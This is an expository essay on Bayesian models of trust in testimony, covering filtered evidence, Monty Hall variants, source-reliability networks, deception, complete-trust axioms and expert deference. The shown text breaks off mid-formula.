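# How a bounded Bayesian reasoner can represent trust in a source's honesty

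## Claims, facts and limited reasoners

A Bayesian reasoner holds beliefs in degrees and revises them by the rules of probability. Much of what a reasoner knows comes from what other people say, such as a doctor's diagnosis, a neighbour's account of an accident, or a theorem in a textbook. To learn from such statements, the reasoner needs beliefs about the speaker as well as the subject. The strongest favourable belief it can have about a speaker is that she never says anything false. Stating that belief in words is much easier than turning it into probabilities that a reasoner with limited time can work out.

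The speaker is the source, and the person who hears her and updates is the listener. A credence is the probability a reasoner gives to a proposition, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

### Bayes' rule and a witness

Bayes' rule tells a reasoner how to change a credence when evidence comes in. For a hypothesis H and evidence E it reads

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where P(H | E) is the credence in H after learning E, and P(E | H) is how probable E would be if H were true. In practice the reasoner takes each hypothesis, multiplies its old credence by the probability of the evidence under it, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

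Suppose a listener has credence 0.2 that a farm gate was open last night. A witness who passed in the dark says that it was open. The listener thinks the witness would say this with probability 0.9 if the gate was open and 0.3 if it was shut. Multiplying each prior credence by the matching likelihood gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for "open" and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for "shut". Dividing the first product by the sum of the two gives a new credence in "open" of 0.18 / 0.42, or about 0.43. The listener's credence has more than doubled, but she still thinks the gate was probably shut. If she had seen the open gate herself, her credence would have gone to 1.

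The claim ("the witness says the gate was open") and the fact ("the gate was open") are different events. A listener who hears the claim has to condition on the claim.

### What the speaker's rule does to a true statement

This is easy to accept when the witness is doubtful, but it also holds when the source says nothing false. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, gives the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads is either two-thirds or one-third. The listener starts out considering both equally likely. Someone flips the coin ten times and truthfully reports that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips came up heads. According to Yudkowsky, the listener's credence that the coin favours heads should now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to mention.

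A later essay, *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, gives a numerical example. Heads is twice as probable on the heads-favouring coin as on the other, so each heads doubles the odds that the coin favours heads and each tails halves them. If the speaker had planned to report flips 4, 6 and 9 however they landed, three heads give odds of 8 to 1, a credence of about 0.89. If she reports every heads and nothing else, the other seven flips must have been tails. Three doublings and seven halvings then give odds of 1 to 16, a credence of about 0.06.

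Suppose instead that the speaker wants the listener to believe that the coin favours heads, so she names exactly three heads, picked at random from those that came up, and says nothing if there are fewer than three. The listener then learns only one thing relevant to the coin's bias from her report, which is that at least three of the ten flips came up heads. This happens 99.7% of the time with the heads-favouring coin and 70% of the time with the other, so the listener's credence that the coin favours heads rises from 0.5 to about 0.59.

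The Monty Hall problem has the same structure, except that a host opens doors instead of a speaker making claims. Steve Selvin posed it in 1975, and Marilyn vos Savant made it famous in a magazine column in 1990. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat, and the contestant may then switch to door 2. Most people think switching makes no difference, because doors 1 and 2 were equally probable at the start and, with door 3 eliminated, each must now have probability 1/2.

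That answer is wrong under the usual assumptions that the host always opens a door the contestant did not pick, always reveals a goat, and chooses at random between two goats. Fallis and Lewis (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, work out the correct answer from the probability of the host's action under each hypothesis. He opens door 3 with probability 1/2 if the car is behind door 1, 1 if it is behind door 2, since he has no other choice, and 0 if it is behind door 3. Multiplying each by the starting credence of 1/3 gives 1/6, 1/3 and 0, which rescale to 1/3, 2/3 and 0, so switching doubles the contestant's chances. People who answer 1/2 have conditioned on "door 3 hides a goat" and left out "the host chose to open door 3". Fallis and Lewis connect this mistake to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, under which a reasoner should take account of everything she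 has learned.

Changing the host's rule changes what the contestant should infer from the same sight. Rosenthal (2008), in *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl*, considers a host who slips and opens a door by accident, and a tired host who opens the lowest-numbered door he can. Yudkowsky adds a host who opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the prize. In every row below, the contestant picks door 1 and then sees a goat behind door 3.

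| The host's rule | Probability of this sight if the car is behind door 1, 2, 3 | Credence in door 2 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a goat door, at random if he has two | 1/2, 1, 0 | 2/3 |
| Falls against door 2 or door 3 by accident | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 |
| Opens the lowest-numbered goat door available | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Opens a goat door, at random, only if the contestant picked the car | 1/2, 0, 0 | 0 |

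The credence in door 2 runs all the way from 0 to 1, and none of these hosts has shown the contestant anything untrue.

Grünwald and Halpern give the general account in *Updating Probabilities*. They call the list of ways the world could be (here, three positions of the car) the naive space. The sophisticated space pairs each way the world could be with what the listener might be told in it. Conditioning in the sophisticated space gives the right answer. It is quicker to condition in the naive space, but this gives the same answer for a report U only if the listener was equally likely to hear U in every world where U is true. Statisticians call this condition "coarsening at random".

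A host who follows the usual rules cannot meet this condition for both doors. When the car is behind door 2, he is certain to open door 3, so the condition requires him to be certain to open door 3 when the car is behind door 1. By the same reasoning, it also requires him to be certain to open door 2 when the car is behind door 1, and he cannot do both. Grünwald and Halpern conclude that the condition holds rather rarely outside game shows too.

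*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives a simpler example of the same failure. A speaker tells a listener either that a die roll is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}, choosing at random when both are true. A listener who hears {1, 2, 3, 4} and updates only on the fact that the roll is in that set gives each of the four numbers a probability of 1/4. The correct probabilities are 1/3 each for 1 and 2 and 1/6 each for 3 and 4, because a 3 or a 4 would have led to the other report half the time.

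### Filtered evidence

A listener receives filtered evidence when someone else chooses which true statements she hears. Yudkowsky's example is a "clever arguer" who must persuade her that box B contains a diamond, using only true statements. If she simply added up his points, she would reach whatever conclusion he wanted. In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky describes how a careful listener would respond. Her credence starts at 0.5 and rises as the arguer talks, because each new point rules out the possibility that he had only the earlier ones. It drops sharply when he stops and draws his conclusion, because she then knows he had nothing more to offer.

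Filtered evidence can still be useful, and Yudkowsky warns against using "that argument was filtered" as an all-purpose excuse for ignoring unwelcome arguments. A listener who knows the filter can correct for it exactly, as with the speaker who reports every heads. The danger is being wrong about the filter. *Heads I Win, Tails?* gives the extreme case of a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. Ten thousand flips will produce about a hundred tails. If the listener wrongly believes that the speaker is impartial, the speaker can make the listener sure that the coin favours tails by truthfully reporting only those tails.

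### Lying, error, selection and random talk

Everyday words like "unreliable" cover several things that a listener has to distinguish. A source lies when she asserts what she believes to be false. She is in error when she asserts what she believes and her belief is wrong. She tells the truth selectively when all her claims are true but she picks them for their effect. She is a randomizer when her claims are independent of the truth, as if she chose them by tossing a coin.

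Under Bayes' rule, these differ in how probable the claim is in each state of the world. A randomizer at the farm gate would say "open" with the same probability whether the gate was open or shut, so the two probabilities cancel and the listener's credence stays at 0.2. A well-informed liar who always says the opposite of what she saw is as useful as an honest witness to a listener who knows her habit. Lying and error can also produce the same probabilities. The witness in the dark said "open" with probability 0.9 when the gate was open and 0.3 when it was shut. A witness with perfect eyesight who lied on one open night in ten and on three shut nights in ten would produce the same two figures, so her claim should move the listener's credence about the gate by the same amount. A liar's falsehoods do tend to follow her interests, unlike mistakes caused by bad eyesight. For many purposes, though,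 a listener can ignore motive and consider only reliability, meaning how closely a source's claims track the truth.

Perfect honesty is the hypothesis that everything the source ever claims is true. This is stricter than the ordinary meaning of honesty, because one sincere mistake refutes it, but also looser, because a perfectly honest source may leave out whatever she likes. All the coin reporters above were perfectly honest. Grünwald and Halpern build the same assumption into their model by admitting only pairs of world and report in which the report is true.

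A listener who is certain that a source is perfectly honest can assign credence 1 to whatever it claims, such as that the 4th flip of a coin came up heads. To infer which way the coin leans, she also needs a view about why the source chose to mention that flip. Perfect honesty is a hypothesis about an unlimited number of claims, including ones the source has not yet made, so no finite run of true claims proves it.

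### What makes a reasoner bounded

So far the listener has only had to deal with ten flips or three doors. Standard probability theory sets no limit on how much she can calculate. It requires credence 1 in every statement that logic guarantees and equal credence in any two logically equivalent statements, which is impossible for a real reasoner. Philosophers call a reasoner who meets these requirements logically omniscient. She never wonders whether some enormous number is prime, because she has already drawn every consequence of the definitions. Real reasoners have logical uncertainty, which is doubt about statements that logic already determines to be true or false but that nobody has yet worked out. If a source announces that the enormous number is prime, an ordinary listener may learn something she could not have found out in a lifetime of calculation, whereas a logically omniscient listener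 learns nothing about the number.

A bounded reasoner is one whose credences a program could compute. Given any statement, the program must return the credence to any requested precision after a finite number of steps, and for practical use it must do so quickly. Grünwald and Halpern use an example to show how soon speed becomes a problem. Suppose each of 100 people may or may not have a disease, which gives 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. A computer system receives statements such as "at least 7 people have the disease", all assumed to be true, and has to rule out the combinations that do not fit. There are too many combinations to list. The system could instead store the statements and check possibilities against them, but the checking may be hard and there may be too many statements to remember. This example uses the naive space, which is easier to handle than the sophisticated one.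 The sophisticated space must also cover what the source would have said in each combination, and Grünwald and Halpern point out that a listener may not know what form that space should take until she has heard the message.

Three notions from mathematical logic mark out what a program can and cannot do, however long it runs.

A set of numbers is computable if some program can correctly determine, in finite time, whether any given number belongs to it. For example, the set of prime numbers is computable because a program can check whether a number is divisible by any smaller whole number greater than 1.

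A set is listable if a program can print its members so that every member eventually appears and nothing else does. The standard example is the set of computer programs that eventually stop. A master program runs every program in turn, a few steps at a time, and prints the name of each one when it stops. If a name has not appeared after a billion steps, its program may run forever or stop at the next step. No program can correctly determine in every case whether a given program stops, so this set is listable but not computable. Every computable set is listable, because a program can test each number in order and print the ones that are members.

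Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The axioms describe how zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication behave. They also allow proof by induction, which shows that a property holds of all numbers by showing that it holds of zero and passes from each number to the next. PA proves, for example, that there are infinitely many primes. PA is a formal system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, such a system needs an algorithm that decides whether any given statement is an axiom, and rules of inference that are just as mechanical. A program can therefore list everything PA proves by working through all possible proofs. But the list will not include every truth about numbers. Bezhanishvili's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* recounts that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that some true sentences in the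 language of PA can be neither proved nor refuted from its axioms.

A source might endlessly recite theorems of Peano arithmetic (PA). If the axioms are true, she is perfectly honest. A listener can check some of her claims by hand and would like to rely on her for those that are too hard to check. But the listener does not know what rule the source follows, and the source could be reciting the output of any program. Trusting her completely across all these possibilities can leave the listener with credences that no program can compute. Can a bounded reasoner hold the hypothesis that a source is perfectly honest, test it against what the source says, and use it to learn things the reasoner could not have worked out alone?

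## Reliability as a variable in a small model

The listener at the farm gate knew how likely the witness was to say "open" if the gate was open, and how likely if it was shut. Listeners seldom know these probabilities. The speaker may be a stranger, or a friend who has never spoken about the subject before. The listener then has to judge both the speaker and the claim from the same few words.

Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, describe Anna, who believes that vaccination does not cause autism and sees an acquaintance on social media endorse the claim that it does. On their account, she should now consider the acquaintance a less reliable source. If she had thought him highly reliable, she should also give the claim a little more credence than before. A model that allows both changes needs one variable for the claim and another for the source's reliability.

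### Three nodes

The smallest such model has three variables. H is the hypothesis, which is true or false. REL is the source's reliability. REP is the report, in which the source says yes or no to H. A Bayesian network is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it directly. Here arrows run from H and REL to REP, because what the source says depends on both whether H is true and how reliable the source is.

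No arrow joins H and REL, so before the report comes in, learning that the acquaintance is reliable would not change Anna's beliefs about vaccines. Merdes and colleagues think this is right for ordinary claims, since the effects of vaccines do not shape the character of the person talking about them. They allow for exceptions, such as the hypothesis that people suffer from confirmation bias, the habit of reading evidence in favour of what one already believes. If that hypothesis were true, every human source would be less reliable.

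To complete the network, the listener needs a prior credence for H, a prior for REL, and the probability of a "yes" under each combination of the two. Bayes' rule then gives the updated credences in H and REL after the source answers.

The listener in this set-up never gets to check the source against the facts. The makers of a pregnancy test can do that by comparing its results with actual pregnancies, which Merdes and colleagues call outcome-based estimation. Anna can only judge the source by how well its claim fits what she already believes, which they call expectation-based updating. This is often the only method available, but it leads a listener who is badly wrong to trust the sources who could correct her less.

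### A truth-teller or a randomizer

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann gave the best-known version of this model in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*. Their source is either reliable or unreliable. A reliable source says yes if H is true and no if H is false. An unreliable source is a randomizer, who says yes with probability *a* whether or not H is true. Bovens and Hartmann usually set *a* to 0.5, which makes the randomizer's answer equivalent to a coin toss.

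The listener has prior credence h in H and prior trust r, which is her credence that the source is reliable. For example, a neighbour she trusts to degree 0.9 tells her there is a wolf in the churchyard, a claim she had given a probability of 0.01. The table shows the prior credence in each combination multiplied by the probability of a "yes" under it.

| Combination | Prior credence | Probability of "yes" | Product | Wolf case |
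|---|---|---|---|---|
| H true, source reliable | hr | 1 | hr | 0.0090 |
| H false, source reliable | (1 − h)r | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H true, source unreliable | h(1 − r) | a | h(1 − r)a | 0.0005 |
| H false, source unreliable | (1 − h)(1 − r) | a | (1 − h)(1 − r)a | 0.0495 |

The products add up to hr + (1 − r)a, which is 0.059 here. The new credence in H is the share of that total from the two rows in which H is true, and the new trust is the share from the two rows in which the source is reliable:

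P(H | yes) = h(r + (1 − r)a) / (hr + (1 − r)a)

P(REL | yes) = hr / (hr + (1 − r)a)

(A reader who looks up the first formula in Merdes and colleagues will find a bracket out of place: they print 1 − ra where the derivation gives (1 − r)a.)

For the wolf, the credence becomes 0.0095 / 0.059, or about 0.16, and the trust becomes 0.009 / 0.059, or about 0.15. The listener now thinks a wolf is sixteen times as likely as she did before, and she has lost most of her trust in her neighbour. The two results are nearly equal because the claim is very unlikely to be true unless the neighbour is reliable. The small difference between them is the probability that the neighbour answered at random and happened to be right.

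Trust goes up after a "yes" exactly when h is greater than a. A reliable source says "yes" as often as H is true, so the listener expects a "yes" from him with probability h, and from a randomizer with probability a. If a is 1/2, a claim she thought more likely than not raises her trust in the source, and one she thought less likely than not lowers it.

This makes the result depend heavily on *a*, the number she has least basis for choosing. Merdes and colleagues note that changing it can have significant effects, and in the wolf case the effects are drastic.

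| a | Credence in the wolf after "yes" | Trust after "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The table of probabilities has a reliable neighbour say yes with certainty whenever H is true, which makes sense only if the listener asked him about the wolf. This makes the model's reliable source more forthcoming than a perfectly honest one, who may keep quiet about the wolf. The bottom rows account for how rarely a neighbour talking at random would mention a wolf, but not for the chance that a reliable neighbour wouldn't mention it either. If a reliable neighbour would have volunteered the news one time in ten, and a randomizer would have mentioned a wolf one time in twenty, all the products shrink by the same factor and the answers go back to 0.16 and 0.15.

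Bovens and Hartmann use the randomizer to represent the listener's ignorance of how an unreliable source comes to say what he says, but they do not claim that real sources toss coins. The listener can still treat a source as partly reliable despite the all-or-nothing split. With r at 0.9 and a at 0.5, she expects him to be right 95% of the time, because the randomizer is right half the time by luck.

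In this model, the listener cannot think of the source as someone who is usually right and occasionally slips. Suppose he answers the same question three times and says yes, no, yes. A source who is always right could not give those answers, so if the listener considers them together, her trust falls to 0 and her credence in H returns to where it began, however high her trust was at the start. She also cannot think of him as a liar, because a "yes" can raise her credence in H or leave it unchanged, but never lower it.

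### From constant truth to constant falsehood

Erik Olsson's 2011 model can represent both a source who makes occasional mistakes and one who lies. Reliability is now a number x between 0 and 1, the probability that what the source says is true. At 1 the source always tells the truth, at 0.5 he is a randomizer, and at 0 everything he says is false. Merdes and colleagues call a source below 0.5 anti-reliable. Such a source need not be malicious. Their example is a measuring instrument with its scale reversed, so that it shows "hot" when it is cold.

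The listener does not know x, so she spreads her credence over its possible values with a distribution f(x), whose mean is m. A source with reliability x says yes with probability x if H is true and 1 − x if H is false. Multiplying and rescaling as before, and averaging over x where only H matters, gives two rules for a "yes":

P(H | yes) = mh / (mh + (1 − m)(1 − h))

new f(x) = f(x) × (xh + (1 − x)(1 − h)) / (mh + (1 − m)(1 − h))

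The distribution affects the credence in H only through its mean. If m is 0.5, the first formula reduces to h and the listener learns nothing about H. This happens if she is sure that the source is a randomizer. It also happens if she is sure that he either always tells the truth or always says what is false, and gives each a probability of one half. In that case, his answer would tell her whether H is true if she knew which kind he was. Because she does not know, a "yes" is as probable to her if H is true as if it is false.

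She may still learn something about the source. Suppose f is flat, so that every value of x is equally likely, and he says that there is a wolf. Her credence in the wolf stays at 0.01, but her mean trust falls from 0.5 to about 0.34, because she thinks his report is probably false. Her credence and mean trust both stay the same only if h is also 0.5. Even then, the report links the two questions, so if she later finds out that H is true, she will trust him more.

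With a set to 0.5, Bovens and Hartmann's model is a special case of Olsson's in which all the credence is on two values, 1 and 0.5. Allowing intermediate values changes how a listener revises her opinion of a source. Suppose she expects him to be right 95% of the time. She could give a probability of 0.9 to his never being wrong and 0.1 to his tossing a coin, as in Bovens and Hartmann's model. Or she could use a smooth distribution concentrated near 1, such as f(x) = 19x¹⁸, which also has a mean of 0.95. When he reports a wolf, her credence in the wolf goes to 0.16 either way, but the accuracy she expects from him drops to 0.58 on the two-point distribution and only to 0.91 on the smooth one. If she allows only for perfect sources and coin-tossers, she can explain a probable mistake only by his being a coin-tosser. If she also allows for everything in between, she can put it down to an ordinary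 slip by a good source. However, a smooth distribution gives zero probability to x being exactly 1.

Merdes and colleagues explain the contrast with two urns, one mostly red and one mostly blue. A listener has to tell from single draws which urn is in front of her. In Olsson's version she also doesn't know the proportions, and the colours might be reversed. In Bovens and Hartmann's version one urn is all red and the other all blue, so a genuine draw shows which urn it is, and she is unsure only whether the ball came from the urn.

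Olsson's extra freedom to treat sources as anti-reliable can mislead a listener. When her neighbour reported a wolf, the mean trust of the listener with the flat distribution fell to 0.34. If he now tells her something about an unrelated matter on which she had no view either way, her credence in it falls from 0.5 to 0.34. Her own opinion about wolves has given her a reason to believe the opposite of whatever he says next, even if there was a wolf and he reported it honestly. Merdes and colleagues find it problematic that a listener's priors should decide whether testimony counts for or against a claim, though they accept that the rules of probability allow it. They also suggest a practical reason to leave anti-reliability out, which is that if consistent liars are rare, a listener who never suspects anyone of being one may end up with more accurate beliefs.

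A single number x also doesn't distinguish mistakes from lies, a distinction an investigator would want to make. In *Deception in evidential reasoning*, Pilditch, Fries and Lagnado (2019) replace the reliability node with one for deception. In their example, the police are holding a man who may be a mob hitman, and two inspectors report on him independently. An honest inspector is right 95% of the time. But both inspectors may be working for the mob. If they are, they know the truth and always say the opposite. The prior probability is 0.1 that the man is the hitman and 0.1 that the inspectors are corrupt.

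If both inspectors say that he is the hitman, Bayes' rule raises the probability of corruption from 0.1 to about 0.52, because two honest inspectors would rarely say something so unlikely, while two corrupt ones would always say it about an innocent man. If both say that he is not the hitman, the probability of corruption falls to about 0.01. If they disagree, it falls to 0, because corrupt inspectors always say the opposite of the truth and therefore always agree with each other.

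Pilditch and colleagues gave this problem to 180 people, who did badly at it. When both inspectors cleared the suspect, only 10% of participants said that corruption had become less likely, and the average estimate of its probability rose. When the inspectors contradicted each other, the average estimate was about 25%, but the correct answer was zero. Participants may have been less foolish than they appear, because zero is correct only if corrupt inspectors always lie. Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge that a real deceiver might sometimes tell the truth to protect his cover, and someone who expects this should not treat a contradiction as proof of innocence.

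### Trust kept outside the calculation

Other methods let a listener discount what an unreliable source says without changing her mind about him. In *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, which predates their book, Bovens and Hartmann give each source two fixed probabilities: p, that he reports a proposition if it is true, and q, that he reports it if it is false. They measure reliability as 1 − q/p, which is 1 for a truth-teller and 0 for a randomizer. The witness at the farm gate scores 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 0.67, and her score stays the same whatever she says.

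They also consider a listener who knows only that her source is better than a randomizer. They suggest working out the credence she would reach for each possible pair p and q, then averaging the results with equal weights. For the wolf, this gives about 0.05. Full conditioning gives about 0.02, because it also treats the report of a wolf as evidence that the source is the sort who reports wolves that are not there, which equal weighting ignores.

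Merdes and colleagues attribute another fixed-reliability model to David Schum and Judea Pearl. In this model, the hypothesis H makes some piece of evidence E more or less likely, and E makes a report of E more or less likely. For example, a doctor might tell a patient that her blood test shows a raised marker, which is evidence of an illness but not a diagnosis. Suppose that the illness has a prior probability of 0.1, that 80% of people with it and 10% of people without it have the marker, and that the doctor passes on the result correctly 95% of the time. The probability of the report is then 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77 if the patient is ill and 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14 if she is not. After the report, her credence that she is ill rises to 0.38, while her confidence in the doctor stays at 95%, however surprising the result.

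Bovens and Hartmann's model can represent the same case with an added node for the marker between the hypothesis and the report. Trust of 0.9 in the doctor, with a at 0.5, gives the same likelihoods, 0.77 and 0.14, and therefore the same credence of 0.38 in the illness. But in this model the patient's trust falls from 0.9 to 0.75, because she had thought a raised marker unlikely. The drop affects her later credences only if the doctor tells her something else.

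Jeffrey conditioning, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, takes trust further out of view. Ordinary conditioning requires the listener to become certain of the evidence. Jeffrey's rule lets her move to any new credence in E, and it then carries the change over to H:

new P(H) = P(H | E) × new P(E) + P(H | not E) × new P(not E)

In the doctor's case P(H | E) is 0.47 and P(H | not E) is 0.02. If the patient's credence in the marker goes to 0.80, her credence in the illness goes to 0.38, in agreement with the other two models. But Jeffrey's rule applies only after she has decided how far to believe what she heard, so she cannot use it to arrive at 0.80. If she reasons that the doctor is right 95% of the time and sets her new credence in the marker at 0.95, she overlooks the fact that raised markers are uncommon, and her credence in the illness goes to 0.45.

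### Complete trust as an axiom

In all of these models, somebody chose the description of unreliability by hand. In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) ask which feature of a listener's behaviour shows that she trusts her source completely, and what remains of Bayesian updating without that feature.

In Noor and Yang's model, a listener hears a signal s and is given a table σ, which states the probability of each signal in each state of the world. They call this table an experiment. A listener with complete trust accepts σ as correct, even if it describes an inaccurate source. For example, if she is told that a thermometer is right 60% of the time, she updates on exactly that figure.

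Noor and Yang infer credences from the bets that a listener prefers before and after a signal. They assume that she ranks bets by expected value to her, using some set of probabilities each time. They then give five axioms for how her preferences should relate to one another.

- *Informational sure-thing principle.* If she would prefer one bet to another after hearing s from table σ, and also after hearing s from table σ′, she should prefer it when chance decides which of the two tables produced s.
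- *Independence of irrelevant details.* When two bets differ only in certain states, her choice between them should depend only on how probable the signal was in those states.
- *Homogeneity.* If the signal's probability shrinks by the same factor in every state, her preferences should stay the same.
- *Consistency with the prior.* Adding the same amount to the signal's probability in every state makes it less informative, so her preferences should move back towards those she had before she heard anything.
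- *Richness.* Different tables can move her in different directions. This rules out someone who never updates.

A listener satisfies all of the axioms if and only if she updates by Bayes' rule on σ. Noor and Yang argue that the Homogeneity axiom expresses complete trust. A common factor cancels in Bayes' rule, so a signal that is twice as likely in one state as in another has the same effect whether it is common or extremely rare. A wary listener reacts differently to rare signals, because their rarity makes her wonder whether σ is the right table.

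Their example is a text message asking for money. A family member asks with probability 2/3 if he needs it and 1/3 if he does not. An acquaintance asks with probability 0.0002 if he needs it and 0.0001 if he does not. Both requests are twice as likely if the sender needs the money. A listener who trusts the sender completely and starts with a 0.5 probability that he needs it will therefore end at 0.67 in both cases.

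Now suppose she assigns probability 0.01 to the message being a scam, which would ask for money whether or not anyone was in need. For the family member, the probability of the message becomes 0.99 × 2/3 + 0.01 = 0.67 if he is in need and 0.99 × 1/3 + 0.01 = 0.34 if he is not. Her credence that he is in need rises to 0.66, almost the same as before. For the acquaintance, the two probabilities are 0.010198 and 0.010099, so her credence that he is in need barely moves from 0.5. Her trust that the message is genuine drops from 0.99 to about 0.015.

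Noor and Yang's main result is that this is the only way to be wary while keeping the other axioms. Anyone who satisfies them all except Homogeneity behaves as though she applied Bayes' rule to a mixture of two tables:

τσ + (1 − τ)ρ

Here τ is her trust in the stated table and ρ is her alternative theory of where the signals come from. If she treats at least one table as uninformative, then τ is unique, and so is ρ whenever τ is below 1. An observer who saw enough of her choices could work out both. Without such a table, the probabilities in ρ may add up to less than 1, as if she allowed for a signal that nobody had mentioned.

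After a signal, the listener's trust in σ becomes τσ(s) / (τσ(s) + (1 − τ)ρ(s)), where σ(s) and ρ(s) are the probabilities she would have given the signal beforehand under each table. If σ describes a source who is always right and ρ describes a randomizer, this is Bovens and Hartmann's formula for trust, with σ(s) equal to h and ρ(s) equal to a. Noor and Yang's theorem gives a reason for Bovens and Hartmann's choice of a mixture, at least for a listener who accepts the other four axioms.

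Besides a randomizer, the alternative ρ can be an average of several rival theories about the source, the output of a process that garbles some signals, or a schemer who passes himself off as truthful and always sends whichever signal favours him. The representation keeps ρ the same whatever table the source announces, which does not fit the schemer. If he wants the listener to believe that a student is brilliant, he will always send a gold star when he has told her that it means brilliance, and never send one when he has told her that it means the opposite. No single ρ covers both cases, so Noor and Yang restrict the result to sets of tables over which the alternative does not change. They also hold τ fixed, which leaves out a listener who becomes suspicious because of what the source claims about his own accuracy.

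Limited trust can make a rational listener look irrational. Suppose σ is right 80% of the time in either state, and the listener gives it a trust of 0.5, with a coin-tosser as the alternative. Starting from a credence of 0.5, she moves to 0.65 on a signal that would take a fully trusting listener to 0.8. Psychologists call such weak updating conservatism and often find it in experiments. If she starts at 0.9, a contrary signal makes her doubt the source, so she discounts it. When signals really do come from σ, her credence after one signal will be 0.914 on average, whereas a fully trusting listener would average 0.9. Someone who starts at 0.1 drifts the other way, to 0.086. Two people who follow Bayes' rule and have the same doubts about the same accurate source can thus be expected to move further apart.

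Experiments are needed to find out how many people are wary in this way. Noor and Yang cite a 2026 working paper by E. Hu, *Confidence in Inference*, which studies updating on series of signals of different lengths. They report that 95% of the subjects in Hu's experiment behaved as though they were not completely confident in the process they were told about. Noor and Yang give this figure in a single sentence, without describing the task or the number of subjects, so it should be treated with caution. It also does not show that those subjects suspected anyone of misleading them, because, as Noor and Yang note, people may depart from a stated table because they did not make the effort to understand it.

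## Perfect honesty as a rule, a hypothesis and a sentence

A listener who has complete trust, as Noor and Yang define it, accepts whatever error rate she is told. She believes in perfect honesty if she also thinks the error rate is zero for every claim the source will ever make. She can hold this belief as a rule for updating, as a hypothesis with a prior probability, or as a single sentence in the language she reasons in.

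### A rule for conditional credences

The rule is that for every statement X the source might make,

P(X | the source says X) = 1

This amounts to giving probability 0 to the combination "the source says X and X is false". A language has only countably many statements, and countably many zeros add up to zero, so the listener is also certain that the source will never say anything false.

The rule limits the probability she can give to hearing a claim. If X is true whenever the source says it, P(the source says X) cannot be higher than P(X). If she gives a probability of 0.01 to there being a wolf in the churchyard and trusts her neighbour completely, she must think it at most 1% likely that he will report one.

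Ordinary conditioning can never revise the rule. When the listener learns some evidence E, her new credence that the source has said X falsely is her old probability that the source says X falsely and E is true, divided by P(E). The numerator is 0, so the result is 0 for any evidence she thought possible. If the neighbour reports a wolf and she finds the churchyard empty, she will conclude that she missed it, even if she had thought she would overlook a wolf only one time in a million. If she had thought it impossible to overlook one, she has observed something with probability 0, and the formula involves dividing by zero. She can then abandon the rule, but conditioning does not determine what she should believe instead.

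### Deferring to an expert

Philosophers have studied similar rules for adopting someone's opinions. Haim Gaifman wrote in 1988 about "expert" probability functions, and Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection in 1984 for a person's attitude to her own future credences. Both have the form

P(q | the expert's credence in q is t) = t

For example, a listener who learns that a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7 should also give it 0.7. If a source speaks only when certain, setting t to 1 gives the complete-trust rule.

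Reflection fails when an expert is unsure of being the expert. Dorst, in *Evidence*, imagines a panel of two people, one of whom is the expert. Imani is certain that she is the expert, while the other panellist has credence 0.5 that she is and 0.5 that he is. Suppose a listener learns that the expert has credence 0.5 in "Imani is the expert". Reflection requires the listener to adopt the same credence. But only the second panellist has that credence, so he must be the expert, and the listener's credence that Imani is the expert should be 0.

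A common repair, New Reflection, is to adopt the opinion the expert would have after learning that his own opinions are the expert's. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is too weak. In its example there are two possibilities, and the expert always assigns probability 0.8 to the false one. A listener who starts with 0.5 on each satisfies New Reflection, because an expert who learned that these were the expert's opinions could work out which possibility was real. Yet if she let him bet on her behalf, he would lose every bet.

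Dorst and colleagues propose Total Trust instead. For a single statement it requires

P(q | the expert's credence in q is at least t) ≥ t

and the full principle extends this to estimates of any quantity. They prove that a listener satisfies it exactly when, for any decision, she expects to do at least as well by using the expert's probabilities as by using her own. Suppose the expert gives a probability of 0.9 to a when a is true and 0.8 to b when b is true, and the listener starts at 0.5. If she learns that his credence in a is 0.9, her own should go to 1, because he has that credence only when a is true. This breaks Reflection but satisfies Total Trust.

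The difference also appears when experts have no doubts about their own standing. In an example from *Local Trust*, Alice is overconfident whenever she is 75% confident. A listener who must decide in advance whether to let Alice choose for her can still expect to do at least as well by delegating as by choosing herself, whatever the payoffs.

For a source who speaks only when certain, however, Total Trust is no less strict than Reflection. With t at 1, it too requires the listener to give probability 1 to whatever the expert is certain of. She must therefore treat it as impossible that the expert is certain of even one falsehood, just as she had to treat a false claim as impossible under the original rule. She can limit this problem by deferring to the expert only on some subjects. Dorst and colleagues mention a forecaster whom one trusts about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to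 throw out last week's bananas.

### A hypothesis with its own prior

To test perfect honesty, the listener has to give it a probability above 0 and below 1. Olsson's model, with its reliability x between 0 and 1, seems to offer a place for it at x = 1. Suppose she starts with a flat distribution over x and can check the source's claims against the facts, and suppose each claim is true with probability x independently of the others. After n checked truths her distribution is (n + 1)xⁿ, and the probability that the next m claims are all true is

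(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

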